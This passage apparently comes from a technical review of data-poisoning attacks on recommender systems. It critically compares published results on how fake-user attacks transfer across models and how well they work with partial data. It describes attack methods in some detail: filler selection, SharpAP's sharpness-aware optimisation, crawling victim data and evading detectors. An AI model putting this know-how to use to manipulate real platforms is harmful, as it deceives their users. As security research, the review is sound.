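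The NeuMF attack's lead is also less certain in some tests than in others. For unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, it is far too large to be chance. For random artists on Last.fm, the NeuMF attack averaged 0.0243 and the random attack 0.0216, with standard deviations across the ten artists of 0.0109 and 0.0098. Each average therefore has a standard error of more than 0.003, which is larger than the 0.0027 difference between them. If both attacks promoted the same artists, an artist-by-artist comparison might still show a consistent lead, but Huang and colleagues do not report one. For MovieLens-1M they give no standard deviations, and the lead of a dozen people rests on five films. Retraining the victim 30 times averages out the randomness of training, but not the luck of which films were chosen as targets.

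### When fake users don't have to click on the target

In the main tests, every fake user clicks the target item as well as the fillers. To measure how much the target click contributes, Huang and colleagues dropped this requirement and let each attack choose 31 items in its usual way. The random, bandwagon and matrix factorization attacks then had no effect for random targets on MovieLens-100K. A fake user who picks 31 of the 1,682 films at random has less than a 2% chance of picking the target, so perhaps one of the 47 fake users would.

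The NeuMF attack still raised the hit ratio from 0.0025 to 0.0064, a gain of about four people instead of 12. Roughly two-thirds of its usual gain therefore depends on making all the fake users click on the target.

Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this version to escape detectors that look for an item with suspiciously many top ratings. That would be a real concern if the fake users never clicked on the target, but in this test some of them probably did. The fake users chose the 31 items with the highest scores in the poison model, and poison training raises the target's scores. Huang and colleagues do not report how many clicked on the target, so we can't tell how much of the promotion came indirectly through related films and how much came from a smaller number of ordinary clicks on the target.

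### A victim with a different number of layers

In the gray-box test, the attacker has all the data and the right algorithm but the wrong number of perceptron layers. Huang and colleagues kept the fake users from the main tests and changed the victim's network to create this mismatch. The table shows HR@10 at an attack size of 5%, with the random attack for comparison:

| Dataset and targets | Random attack, original victim | Random attack, changed victim | NeuMF attack, original victim | NeuMF attack, changed victim |
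|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.0078 | 0.0083 | 0.0151 | 0.0150 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0206 | 0.0141 |
| Last.fm, random | 0.0216 | 0.0189 | 0.0243 | 0.0214 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.0118 | 0.0101 | 0.0161 | 0.0184 |

Despite the wrong guess, the attack did as well as before on random films and better on unpopular artists. But the new victim may be easier to manipulate. The random attack helps to check this because it ignores the model, so any change in its results reflects either how easy the new victim is to manipulate or chance.

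For random artists on Last.fm, both attacks lost about 12% of their hit ratio. The new victim was apparently a little harder to manipulate, and using the wrong surrogate did not weaken the NeuMF attack further. For unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, the random attack did slightly better on the new victim, while the NeuMF attack lost almost a third of its effect, falling from 19 people to 13, seemingly because the attacker had guessed the wrong model. The improvement for unpopular artists is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason for fake users to work better on a network the attacker didn't expect. It suggests that differences of 0.002 between these hit ratios mean little.

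In one case, a smaller attack did worse on the changed victim. With seven fake users on Last.fm (an attack size of 1%), the NeuMF attack gained three people for random artists when the attacker knew the network, but about one after the change, as did the random attack. These numbers are too small to show that the advantage disappeared, but they also don't support the paper's general conclusion that the attack transfers better than its rivals.

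This test also shows that relative gains can mislead. For random artists at an attack size of 5%, the attack raised the hit ratio by 2.05 percentage points on the changed victim, compared with 2.19 on the original one. Huang and colleagues report these gains as "by about 22.8 times" on the changed victim and 9.1 times on the original, so a reader could easily conclude that the attack works better when the attacker knows less. The multiple is larger for the changed victim because it recommended these artists less often before the attack, with a hit ratio of 0.0009 instead of 0.0024.

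Changing the number of layers may have altered the victim only slightly, though Huang and colleagues do not give the number before or after. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, a perceptron model without the matrix factorization half of NeuMF put the right film in the top ten for 68.7% of MovieLens users with one hidden layer, 70.2% with three and 70.7% with four. These figures come from the same kind of 101-film test as the comparison by Rendle and colleagues. A related model in *Dual-embedding based Neural Collaborative Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2021) also changed little on Last.fm, scoring 88.2% with one layer and 88.6% with four. In NeuMF, the matrix factorization half also stays the same when the perceptron changes.

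Two models with the same accuracy can recommend different items, and the lower starting point on Last.fm suggests that these two did. The attack's success therefore makes it unlikely that the fake users work only against an exact copy of the attacker's network, which was a reasonable worry because the attack takes its fillers from one particular model. But the surrogate and the victim had the same general design and learned from the same clicks, so the result gives little evidence of how the attack would perform against an autoencoder or a graph model.

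### An attacker who sees 30% of the data

Two further tests limited which ratings the attacker could see. In one, the attacker saw a random 30% of the ratings, and in the other, all the ratings of 30% of the users. The victim trained on all the ratings in both tests. Both used random targets on MovieLens-1M and 302 fake users, and the attacker again knew the victim's network.

| Attack | All data | 30% of ratings | 30% of users |
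|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0057 |
| Matrix factorization attack | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| NeuMF attack | 0.0099 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |

With only 30% of the ratings, the NeuMF attack gained about 46 people, compared with 50 when it had all of them. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need the complete table, at least on data like these. But 30% of MovieLens-1M is still about 300,000 ratings, an average of 50 per user and three times as many as in all of MovieLens-100K. In the much sparser Amazon video data, the same percentage would leave fewer than two ratings per item. The result probably depends heavily on the density of the film data.

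Chance in the choice of fillers seems a more likely explanation for the bandwagon results than the one Huang and colleagues give, that this attack "heavily relies" on the observed data. Only three of each fake user's 30 fillers come from the list of popular films, and the other 27 are random. A less accurate list therefore seems unlikely to reduce the attack's gain by a third and make it weaker than an attack with purely random fillers. If so, chance can move these averages by 0.002, which is as large as the NeuMF attack's lead over the bandwagon attack when both had all the data.

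Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, object that Huang and colleagues demonstrated transfer "under unrealistic assumptions". Their comparison of attacks lists this one as needing all the training data and the victim's architecture, which is a little harsh, because the attack did work with 30% of the data. But Huang and colleagues relaxed only one assumption at a time, while an outsider would usually have neither all the training data nor the architecture. Their attacker still had all the clicks when it guessed the wrong number of layers, and still knew the network when it had only 30% of the clicks.

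Yang and colleagues also argue that impractical attacks can make recommenders look safer than they are. That may be true of the NeuMF attack, which never checks whether other fillers would have had a larger effect on the victim model. A better design might therefore achieve more with the same 47 or 302 fake users.

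## Experiments in which the victim model differs from the surrogate

When Huang and colleagues changed the number of layers, the attacker still knew that the victim was a NeuMF model, which most outsiders wouldn't know. In the experiments below, the attacker has all the interaction data and designs fake users against one kind of recommender. The researchers then train other kinds on the poisoned data.

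### From a random walk to matrix factorization

In 2018, Fang and colleagues tested their attack at two levels of attacker ignorance. In the milder test, the attacker lacked only the victim's restart probability and guessed 0.3. The attack was strongest when the true value was 0.3 and weaker at other values. Fang and colleagues conclude that it still clearly beat the older attacks, but they compare it with those attacks' results at 0.3. This comparison is not quite fair, because the random attack might also do better or worse at other values.

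In the harder test, the victim used matrix factorization instead. The table shows HR@10 for random targets at an attack size of 1%:

| Dataset and victim | No attack | Random attack | Attack designed on the random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random walk | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | 0.0069 |
| MovieLens-100K, matrix factorization | 0.0104 | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |
| Amazon video, random walk | 0.0019 | 0.0377 | 0.0625 |
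| Amazon video, matrix factorization | 0.0001 | 0.4142 | 0.4158 |

On the Amazon data, the attack gained 42 percentage points on matrix factorization, which it was not designed for, compared with 6 points on its own surrogate. The 51 fake users got the average target recommended to about 2,100 of the 5,073 real users. But the random attack reached only eight fewer users, so almost any 51 fake accounts would have worked, and the result is almost no evidence about whether well-chosen fillers transfer. Fang and colleagues explain that matrix factorization performs poorly on sparse data, and that the fake users make the target one of the few items with many ratings.

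On MovieLens-100K, the attack lost more than half of its gain when the victim model differed from the surrogate, and it no longer outperformed the random attack. At an attack size of 5%, it regained part of its lead, but this amounted to fewer than three of the 943 users.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) used a different surrogate, which finds the 30 users most similar to a given user and recommends what they liked. One of the victims was a neural collaborative filtering model. On a smaller version of the Amazon video data, with 2% fake users and lists of 20, the attack raised this victim's hit ratio from 0.0055 to 0.3260. The random attack reached only 0.0652, so the choice of fillers did matter here after the transfer. The gain of 32 percentage points was again larger than the gain on the surrogate, which was about 18 points for random targets.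 On MovieLens-100K, the gain shrank from 8.5 points on the surrogate to 1.7 on the neural model.

The 2019 study suggests that attacks transfer because different recommenders learn similar correlations from the same histories. That seems right but incomplete, since it can't explain why an attack would get stronger on a model the attacker didn't plan for. The victim model's own weakness must also contribute.

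### RevAdv against six kinds of model

Tang and colleagues ran a broader test on Gowalla, a set of check-ins by 13,100 users at 14,000 venues. They added 131 fake users to promote five venues at once and counted a hit if any of the five appeared in a user's top 50. This makes their hit ratios much higher than HR@10 for a single item would be.

The surrogates were WRMF and ItemAE. The victims were those two models plus NeuMF, Mult-VAE, CML (collaborative metric learning) and ItemCF. CML scores an item by the distance between its vector and the user's, instead of by a dot product. ItemCF has no trained vectors and recommends items that share many users with the items a person already has.

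WRMF and ItemAE each suffered most from fake users designed on themselves. The ItemAE attack also did well against Mult-VAE, perhaps because both are autoencoders. Most of the attacks lost much of their strength against ItemCF, but the WRMF attack that unrolled part of the training did not. The next table shows how many percentage points that attack added to HR@50:

| Target venues, by number of clicks | WRMF (surrogate) | ItemAE | NeuMF | Mult-VAE | CML | ItemCF |
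|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Bottom half | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

For the most popular venues, the attack gained almost three times as much on ItemCF as on the surrogate, but only a fifth as much on NeuMF. For slightly less popular venues, it gained more on NeuMF than on the surrogate. The rate of transfer between two models is therefore not fixed. However, each row of results seems to rest on a single set of five venues, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

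Tang and colleagues found the attack weaker for unpopular items, possibly because their vectors lie farther from those of real users, but this holds only for absolute gains. On WRMF, the hit ratio of venues in the bottom half by popularity rose 37-fold, while that of the most popular venues rose by 39%. They also found that the fake users blended in with real users in WRMF's vector space but looked suspicious in Mult-VAE's, so an attacker who checks only the surrogate could also misjudge how easy the fake users are to spot in the victim model.

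### The 2026 case that attacks overfit their surrogate

In April 2026, Xie and colleagues argued that gradient attacks overfit to the surrogate by exploiting peculiarities that other models don't share. Their leading example is RevAdv, which was designed on WRMF. On MovieLens-1M, it raised HR@10 by 32% on WRMF itself, but by only 16% on BPR, 22% on LightGCN and 18% on SGL. SGL adds contrastive training to LightGCN, making altered copies of the user-item graph and training the model to give each user or item similar vectors in every copy.

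The data contain only the five-star ratings, about 226,000 from 6,014 users. The attacker adds 60 fake users with up to 38 items each. A user counts as a hit if at least one of five random targets appears on their list.

The percentages are relative gains, and they represent few people. In another experiment on the same dataset, Xie and colleagues report an HR@10 of 0.0125 for RevAdv on BPR and 0.0186 on LightGCN. If the hit ratios in the leading example were the same, its gains of 16% and 22% would amount to about 10 and 20 extra people.

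To improve transfer, Xie and colleagues propose SharpAP (sharpness-aware poisoning). Ideally, the attacker would consider every model that fits the poisoned data well, find the one on which the attack works worst, and improve the attack on that one. Nobody can search all possible models, so SharpAP searches only close to the trained surrogate. This adds a third problem between the two that RevAdv solves:

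Outer problem: choose F to minimize the worst attack loss found in the middle problem

Middle problem: choose Δ, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, to maximize A(R(θ* + Δ))

The inner problem is still ordinary training on the real and fake data, which gives θ*.

Here Δ is a small shift in the surrogate's parameters, and ε limits its size. Suppose one fake table has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate, which rises to 2.0 after the worst shift, while another starts at 1.2 and rises only to 1.5. RevAdv selects the first table because its initial loss is lower, while SharpAP selects the second because it compares the losses after the worst shift.

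SharpAP doesn't solve the middle problem exactly. It computes g, the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the trained parameters, and takes one step of length ε in that direction:

Δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

It then calculates how to change the fake data as if the surrogate had the shifted parameters. The rest works as in RevAdv. The extra step adds little running time. On MovieLens-1M, it lengthened a RevAdv run from 465 seconds to 483.

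### The full results behind the headline

Xie and colleagues also report HR@20 for three datasets and a fifth model, SimGCL, another contrastive variant of LightGCN. The next table expresses the gains as the number of additional real users who saw one of the five random targets. The attacker used WRMF as the surrogate throughout, and the attack size was 1%.

| Victim | MovieLens-1M, RevAdv | MovieLens-1M, with SharpAP | Gowalla, RevAdv | Gowalla, with SharpAP | Amazon books, RevAdv | Amazon books, with SharpAP |
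|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (surrogate) | 78 | 102 | 21 | 30 | 11 | 17 |
| BPR | 23 | 84 | 20 | 58 | 5 | 13 |
| LightGCN | 45 | 135 | 87 | 150 | 7 | 16 |
| SGL | 15 | 35 | 84 | 126 | 6 | 16 |
| SimGCL | 31 | 49 | 45 | 68 | 27 | 38 |
| *Fake users* | *60* | *60* | *131* | *131* | *526* | *526* |

On MovieLens-1M, RevAdv reached the most people on its own surrogate, WRMF, consistent with the paper's headline result. On Gowalla, it reached four times as many people on LightGCN and SGL as on WRMF. The relative gains were about 66% on both graph models and 13% on WRMF, the reverse of the paper's leading example. On the Amazon book data, the attack gained more than twice as many people on SimGCL as on WRMF, and about half as many on the other three victims. Its absolute effect was also very small, with 526 fake accounts gaining 11 people on WRMF.

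Even on MovieLens-1M, the ranking of the models depends on whether the gain is relative or absolute. The attack increased the number of users who were shown one of the targets by 34% on SimGCL and 21% on WRMF, but the increase on WRMF amounted to more than twice as many users, because WRMF had already shown one of the targets to 6.1% of users before the attack, compared with 1.5% for SimGCL. The results also vary enough across the ten runs that chance could explain the differences in relative gain between WRMF, LightGCN and SGL.

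The popularity of the targets can also change which models the attack affects most. In a separate test on MovieLens-1M, Xie and colleagues took the targets from the most popular fifth of the films. RevAdv raised HR@20 from 0.0742 to 0.1035 on SGL, an increase of 39% or 176 people, and from 0.0871 to 0.1107 on WRMF, the surrogate, an increase of 27% or 142 people. With random targets, the increase in people had been smallest on SGL out of all five models.

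Attacks weaken on other models less regularly than the leading example suggests. SharpAP increased RevAdv's gain on every victim in all three datasets, and it did the same for four other gradient attacks. On MovieLens-1M, it tripled the number of people reached on LightGCN, from 45 to 135.

### Whether a small region can stand for other architectures

Xie and colleagues support SharpAP with a proof. If the victim's parameters θᵛ lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, and the gradient of the attack loss changes smoothly, with a constant M limiting how fast, then:

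A(θᵛ) ≤ A(θ*) + ε‖g‖ + Mε²/2

The first term on the right is the attack loss on the surrogate. The second is large when small changes in the parameters could greatly weaken the attack. Ordinary attacks reduce only the first term, while SharpAP approximately reduces the sum of the two.

The mathematics is correct, but the assumption about distance is hard to believe for the models in the experiments. Xie and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on the same data end up in a fairly small region because they all represent users and items as vectors. However, rotating all the vectors together changes no score, so two WRMF models can make identical recommendations and still be far apart. A NeuMF model also has perceptron weights that don't exist in WRMF, so the distance between the two isn't defined.

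The region is also tiny. The experiments use ε = 0.05, which, as the formula is written, limits the length of the whole shift. A WRMF model of this dataset has about 9,300 user and item vectors, so a shift spread evenly across them would move each by about 0.0005. Retraining WRMF from a new random start would probably move them much farther, and switching to LightGCN would probably change them even more.

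The proof therefore doesn't explain why SharpAP works on other architectures, although a related reason might. Fake users that remain effective when the model changes slightly may depend less on chance details of one training run and more on patterns in the data that any model would learn. SharpAP also increased the gain on WRMF from 78 people to 102, even though the surrogate was already the same kind of model as the victim, so at least part of the benefit must come from a better attack in general.

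Choosing ε is also a problem in practice. When ε is too small, SharpAP behaves like RevAdv, and when it is too large, the shifted model no longer resembles a trained recommender. Xie and colleagues show this by measuring success on LightGCN, one of the victims, but a real attacker would have to choose ε without that measurement.

An ensemble represents different architectures more directly. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) trains several recommenders on the same data and ranks items by a weighted average of their positions. If three equally weighted models rank an item 2nd, 5th and 11th, its average position is 6th. The weights should ideally match the victim's behavior, but an attacker who knows nothing about the victim has no basis for setting them. Tang and colleagues also suggest an ensemble.

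### Changing the surrogate instead of the victim

Most of these experiments keep the surrogate fixed and compare victims, but some victims are harder to manipulate than others whatever the surrogate. Measuring how much a poor match between surrogate and victim weakens the attack by itself requires keeping the victim fixed and changing the surrogate.

Xie and colleagues repeated the MovieLens-1M test with LightGCN as the surrogate. Against a LightGCN victim, RevAdv gained 69 people with the matching surrogate and 45 with WRMF. Against a WRMF victim, it gained 78 with the matching surrogate and 54 with LightGCN. The mismatched surrogate therefore reduced RevAdv's gain by about a third. Across RevAdv and the four other gradient attacks, the matching surrogate produced the larger gain in all ten comparisons, and the mismatched one reduced the gain by between 4% and 36%, with a median of 18%.

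This is probably the best available estimate of how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture, but it covers only two models and one dataset. In the second set of results, the hit ratio of SimGCL before any attack is 0.0242, compared with 0.0152 in the first set, and two of the SharpAP results match the first set to four decimal places. These oddities could be copying errors, although neither affects the ten comparisons.

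By the same estimate, SharpAP gained 135 people on LightGCN with a surrogate that didn't match the victim model, about twice as many as RevAdv gained with a matching one. On this evidence, a better search helps an attacker more than learning which architecture the platform uses.

*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* found a similar loss on data from DouBan, a Chinese review site. Against a LightGCN victim, the attack reached an HR@50 of 0.0023 when the attacker had full knowledge of the victim (white-box), 0.0021 when the attacker trained a separate LightGCN as the surrogate, and 0.0019 when the surrogate was NGCF, a more complicated graph model. The three settings ranked the same way against four contrastive victims, and attacks with the NGCF surrogate kept 77% to 92% of the white-box hit ratio. Some of the loss therefore comes from not having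 the victim's exact trained parameters, even when the architecture is right.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied surrogates most directly, in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*. They tested RevAdv and their own attack, Leg-UP, which trains a neural network to produce fake users. The table shows HR@10 on Amazon ratings of tools, with 50 fake users and 1,208 real ones. IAutoRec and UAutoRec are autoencoders that work on the item columns and user rows of the rating matrix, respectively. SVD++, SVD and NMF are forms of matrix factorization, and Slope One uses average differences between the ratings of pairs of items.

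| Victim | RevAdv, IAutoRec surrogate | RevAdv, SVD++ surrogate | Leg-UP, IAutoRec surrogate | Leg-UP, SVD++ surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAutoRec | 0.1858 | 0.1998 | 0.7083 | 0.9348 |
| UAutoRec | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0041 | 1.0000 |
| SVD | 0.7052 | 0.7125 | 0.7167 | 0.7336 |
| NMF | 0.0067 | 0.0070 | 0.0573 | 0.0616 |
| NeuMF | 0.0056 | 0.0062 | 0.0157 | 0.0169 |
| Slope One | 0.1481 | 0.1596 | 0.2301 | 0.4162 |

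RevAdv's hit ratio ranged from zero to about 71% depending on the victim, but changing the surrogate never moved it by more than 1.4 percentage points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the surrogate usually makes little difference. Leg-UP is a partial exception. It reached five UAutoRec users with one surrogate and all 1,208 with the other. On Amazon grocery ratings, the same change of surrogate raised the hit ratio on UAutoRec from 0.7880 to 1.0000, but most other results barely changed.

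Leg-UP was more effective with SVD++ as the surrogate than with IAutoRec against every victim model on both datasets, even when the victim was also IAutoRec. SVD++ may simply be easier to optimize against.

### Why the surrogate matters in some tests and not in others

The surrogate affects only the fillers and, in some attacks, their ratings, so it can't matter much when the fake ratings of the target item are enough on their own to promote it. In the tools data, an average item has between three and four ratings, and the attack adds 50 to its target. A model such as SVD, which ranks items by predicted stars, will probably predict a high rating for such an item for most people, whatever else the fake users rated. The same seems to have happened when Fang and colleagues attacked matrix factorization on the Amazon video data.

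On MovieLens-1M, Xie and colleagues found that the random attack gained about four people on WRMF, compared with 78 for RevAdv. Nearly all of RevAdv's gain there depended on well-chosen fillers, so a bad surrogate could greatly weaken the attack. On Gowalla, an attack that combined popular and random fillers achieved half of RevAdv's gain on LightGCN. This suggests that RevAdv did better on LightGCN than on its own surrogate partly because LightGCN was easy to manipulate on these data.

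Contrastive models may be easy to manipulate more generally. In the DouBan tests, the random attack reached an HR@50 of 0.0010 on LightGCN and 0.0058 on SimGCL. The study argues that contrastive training spreads the vectors out more evenly, which gives obscure items a better chance of ending up near many users. That would help explain why SimGCL had the largest relative gain with random targets on MovieLens-1M and the Amazon book data, though not on Gowalla.

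No model is the most vulnerable in every study. Yang and colleagues, who used data with written reviews, found LightGCN more robust than WRMF and neural collaborative filtering. They also report that PGA, the 2016 gradient attack on matrix factorization, fails to transfer to LightGCN. In Xie and colleagues' tests on Gowalla, however, PGA raised LightGCN's HR@20 from 0.0099 to 0.0157, almost as much as RevAdv did, and had little effect on WRMF. All poisoning attacks work through the data, and their results still vary this much, so working through the data does not by itself justify Mao and colleagues' expectation that their own attack will transfer well.

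Similarity between the surrogate and the victim would be a more useful explanation of how well attacks transfer if researchers measured it. A shared architecture is a poor predictor. SGL is built on LightGCN, yet RevAdv gained only 7 people on SGL when the surrogate was LightGCN and 15 when it was WRMF. Comparing the models' recommendations would make more sense. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) does this for recommenders built on large language models, measuring how far the surrogate and the victim agree on lists of 5 to 100 items. Agreement rose with the length of the list, partly because longer lists cover more of the catalog and overlap more by chance. An attacker who can see the recommendations made to a few accounts could use the same measure to choose a surrogate or set the weights of an ensemble.

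## Experiments in which the attacker sees only part of the data

In the transfer experiments, the attacker had the victim's whole interaction table and had to guess only the model. Other researchers limit the attacker's data instead, because they doubt an outsider could collect the whole table.

### Whether outsiders can get interaction data

Some interaction data is easy to find. Ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, researchers collected Gowalla check-ins through the service's public API, and Netflix released about 100 million customer ratings for a competition in 2006. *ToDA* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes the data that recommenders learn from as "usually accessible".

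In *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (2021), Zhang, Tian and colleagues also describe user data as usually public but doubt that an attacker could get all of it. Platforms may restrict access or alter records to protect privacy, and may limit how much one visitor can download. In *Spattack* (2026), Yan, Qiao and colleagues go further, calling it "often unrealistic" to assume access to all or much of the interaction history, because such data is typically sparse, distributed or privacy-protected.

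Privacy is the strongest of these three reasons. Sparse data gives an attacker less information, but it is no harder to collect. "Distributed" mainly describes federated recommenders, which train on users' devices and send only model updates to a central server. Yan and colleagues study this kind. Privacy matters for any platform that learns from clicks, views and purchases. Xie and colleagues study this kind of data because it is common in real applications, but their attacker can see all of it.

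How well an attack works with partial data depends on what the platform trains on. A shop may show star ratings to everyone while its recommender learns from purchases that only the shop can see. An attacker who crawls the ratings then gets a biased sample of the purchases, because it includes only those that customers rated. Experiments on MovieLens don't reproduce this bias, because researchers convert the ratings to clicks and draw both the attacker's data and the victim's from the same table.

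Some attacks work even when the interaction data is kept private. A federated recommender sends its item vectors and other shared parameters to every participating device. The attackers in *Spattack* see no interaction data, but they know a good deal about the model from these parameters. They use this knowledge to send back manipulated updates instead of fake ratings.

### Why a random sample is the easiest case

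An attacker's copy of the data can be incomplete or wrong in several ways:

| What the attacker has | How this could happen | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of ratings | Rarely, outside experiments | Rare items have too few ratings |
| All the ratings of some users | A crawl of public profiles | Other users may have different tastes |
| Noisy data | The platform alters records for privacy | False links between items |
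| Outdated data | An old crawl or a released dataset | New items are missing, and tastes have changed |
| Data from another platform | A public research dataset | Different users and often different items |

Suppose the attacker sees each rating with probability p. An item with n ratings then has about pn of them in the sample. Two items that c users have both rated have about p²c shared users in the sample, because both of a user's ratings have to be included. Each kind of count shrinks by a roughly constant factor, so the most popular items and the strongest links between items mostly stay the same. The sample also comes from the same users, catalog and period as the victim's training data.

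If the attacker sees each rating independently with probability p = 0.3, two films with 100 shared users will share about nine in the sample. If the attacker instead sees every rating from a random 30% of users, the films will share about 30. Whole histories should therefore make it easier to tell which items go together, but the NeuMF attack of Huang and colleagues did about equally well with either kind of 30% sample.

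Random samples are least accurate for items with few ratings. An item with four ratings has a 24% chance of being missing from a 30% sample. This error shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias of a real crawl may not. For example, a crawler that follows links from bestsellers will find too many fans of bestsellers however long it runs.

### Smaller shares of the victim's own data

In *RecAD*, Wang and colleagues varied the share of the training data given to two attacks, RevAdv and Leg-UP. Both attacks improved with more data, apart from a slight fluctuation for RevAdv at 50%. The results appear as curves without printed values, so it is hard to say how much an attack weakens when it loses a given share of the data. In the library's main comparison, RevAdv still promoted its targets on all three datasets with 20% of the data. The attackers in these experiments still have real records from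 the victim's training data.

Liu and colleagues gave every attack a random 25% of the data and trained the victim recommenders on the full dataset. Their own attack, ToDA, doesn't need a surrogate recommender. It uses a diffusion model, a type of model best known for generating images. ToDA compresses a real user's history into a short vector, adds random noise, and then removes the noise in small steps while steering the result toward the target item. Decoding the vector produces a fake user who resembles a real one but has tastes that suit the target item.

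The table shows HR@10 with 50 fake users:

| Dataset and victim | Random attack | NeuMF attack | Leg-UP | ToDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, matrix factorization | 0.0711 | 0.0946 | 0.0819 | 0.1156 |
| MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | 0.0823 | 0.0853 | 0.0876 | 0.0971 |
| MovieLens-100K, neural collaborative filtering | 0.0708 | 0.0817 | 0.0946 | 0.1016 |
| Gowalla, matrix factorization | 0.0188 | 0.0212 | 0.0231 | 0.0270 |
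| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.0234 | 0.0286 | 0.0266 | 0.0294 |
| Gowalla, neural collaborative filtering | 0.0396 | 0.0360 | 0.0375 | 0.0562 |

ToDA beat the random attack every time, so a quarter of the data is enough to choose useful fillers. The older attacks were less reliable. The NeuMF attack and Leg-UP both did worse than random fillers against neural collaborative filtering on Gowalla.

On a third dataset, FilmTrust, which contains film ratings, every attack reached a hit ratio between 0.18 and 0.20. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's sparsity and small size. Sparsity alone is a poor explanation, because Gowalla is much sparser and the attacks' results differed more there. The targets may already have had a hit ratio near 0.18 before the attack, but the comparison doesn't include results for the clean system. It also has no run in which the attacker sees all the data, so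 it ranks the attacks when 25% is visible without measuring how much the missing 75% reduced their hit ratios.

The attacker in this experiment still has a lot of data even when it is "incomplete", with about 257,000 real check-ins on Gowalla. ToDA uses real users' histories as templates for the fake histories.

### Missing clicks and false ones

Zhang and colleagues combined missing data with noise. Their attacker sees a random 90% of the interactions, mixed with randomly altered records equal to 10% of the original data. The attacker doesn't know the victim model and uses WRMF as the surrogate.

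They propose two attacks. RAPU-G solves the same kind of bi-level problem as RevAdv, but first estimates which records are genuine. An empty cell may be a click that the platform removed, and a recorded click may be false. For a recorded click, the estimate is:

P(genuine) = Γ·N(1; r̂, σ²) / [Γ·N(1; r̂, σ²) + (1 − Γ)·N(1; r̄, σ²)]

Γ is the estimated share of unaltered records for that user and item, r̂ is the surrogate's predicted score, and r̄ is the average value of a cell. N(1; m, σ²) is the height at 1 of a normal curve with mean m and variance σ². Zhang and colleagues start with Γ = 0.8 and σ = 0.3, and r̄ is about 0.06 on MovieLens-100K. With these values, the formula gives a recorded click a 99.8% chance of being genuine if the surrogate predicts 0.9, and a 68% chance if it predicts 0. The attack then gives the doubtful click less weight when it trains the surrogate, and repeats the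 estimate. However, a real click on a film outside someone's usual taste also looks doubtful and so gets less weight.

The second attack, RAPU-R, is a shortcut that ran more than ten times faster than RevAdv. It calculates the vector a fake user would need to pull the target item toward real users, then looks for fillers that would produce it. It searches only the most popular 10% of items, because popular items keep enough ratings in a damaged dataset for the surrogate to estimate their vectors accurately.

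The next table shows the gain in HR@50, in percentage points, at an attack size of 1%. A user counts as a hit if any of the five targets appears on their top-50 list. The neural victim model is the matrix factorization half of NeuMF.

| Dataset and victim | Random attack | RevAdv | RAPU-G | RAPU-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, WRMF | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| MovieLens-100K, neural | 2.9 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
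| MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Amazon video, WRMF | 6.4 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Amazon video, neural | 4.7 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 7.4 |
| Amazon video, LightGCN | 4.5 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 11.1 |

RevAdv has no protection against bad data, yet it beat the random attack in every row of the table, so an ordinary attack evidently still works when the attacker's data is this damaged. RAPU-G did even better, but it also favors popular items as fillers and uses a different attack loss, so its estimate of which records are genuine may not explain the whole improvement.

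When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of false records on MovieLens-100K to 20%, RevAdv did no better against WRMF than much simpler attacks, while RAPU-G kept a clear lead. False records may do more harm than missing ones because they distort the comparison between items. If 20,000 false clicks are spread evenly over the 1,682 films, each film gets about 12. That matters little for a film with 200 real ratings, but for a film with three, most of the records would be false.

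Apart from the noise, this attacker is well informed. It has 90% of the real interactions, compared with 30% in the test by Huang and colleagues.

### Learning from Yelp to attack another platform

*Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces PC-Attack, which first trains on data from Yelp and then attacks recommenders on other platforms for films, car products or tools. It doesn't assume that the two platforms share any users or items, so it can't learn that fans of one item also like another. Instead, it learns what the neighborhoods of users and items typically look like in a network of interactions. For each user or item, it builds two descriptions of the neighborhood and trains a neural network to give them similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of different users and items apart.

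The attacker still needs some of the victim's data. To get it, they start with a popular item, find people who chose it, and collect other items those people chose, up to 10% of the data. Zeng and colleagues point out that Amazon and the electronics shop Newegg list popular products on their homepages, and that buyers' pages may show other purchases. The attacker must also know which users have interacted with the target item, and how many users and items the platform has.

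This sample is more realistic than a random one because a crawler could collect it. In a test on FilmTrust, starting the crawl from a random item worked almost as well as starting from the most popular one, but starting from an item with at most three interactions worked much worse.

The rival attacks in the main experiment had all the victim's data. Every attack used 50 fake users, which is 1.7% of the real users in the car data, 4.1% in the tools data and 6.4% in FilmTrust. Some of the HR@50 results were:

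| Dataset and victim | Random attack | PC-Attack, up to 10% of the data | PC-Attack, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
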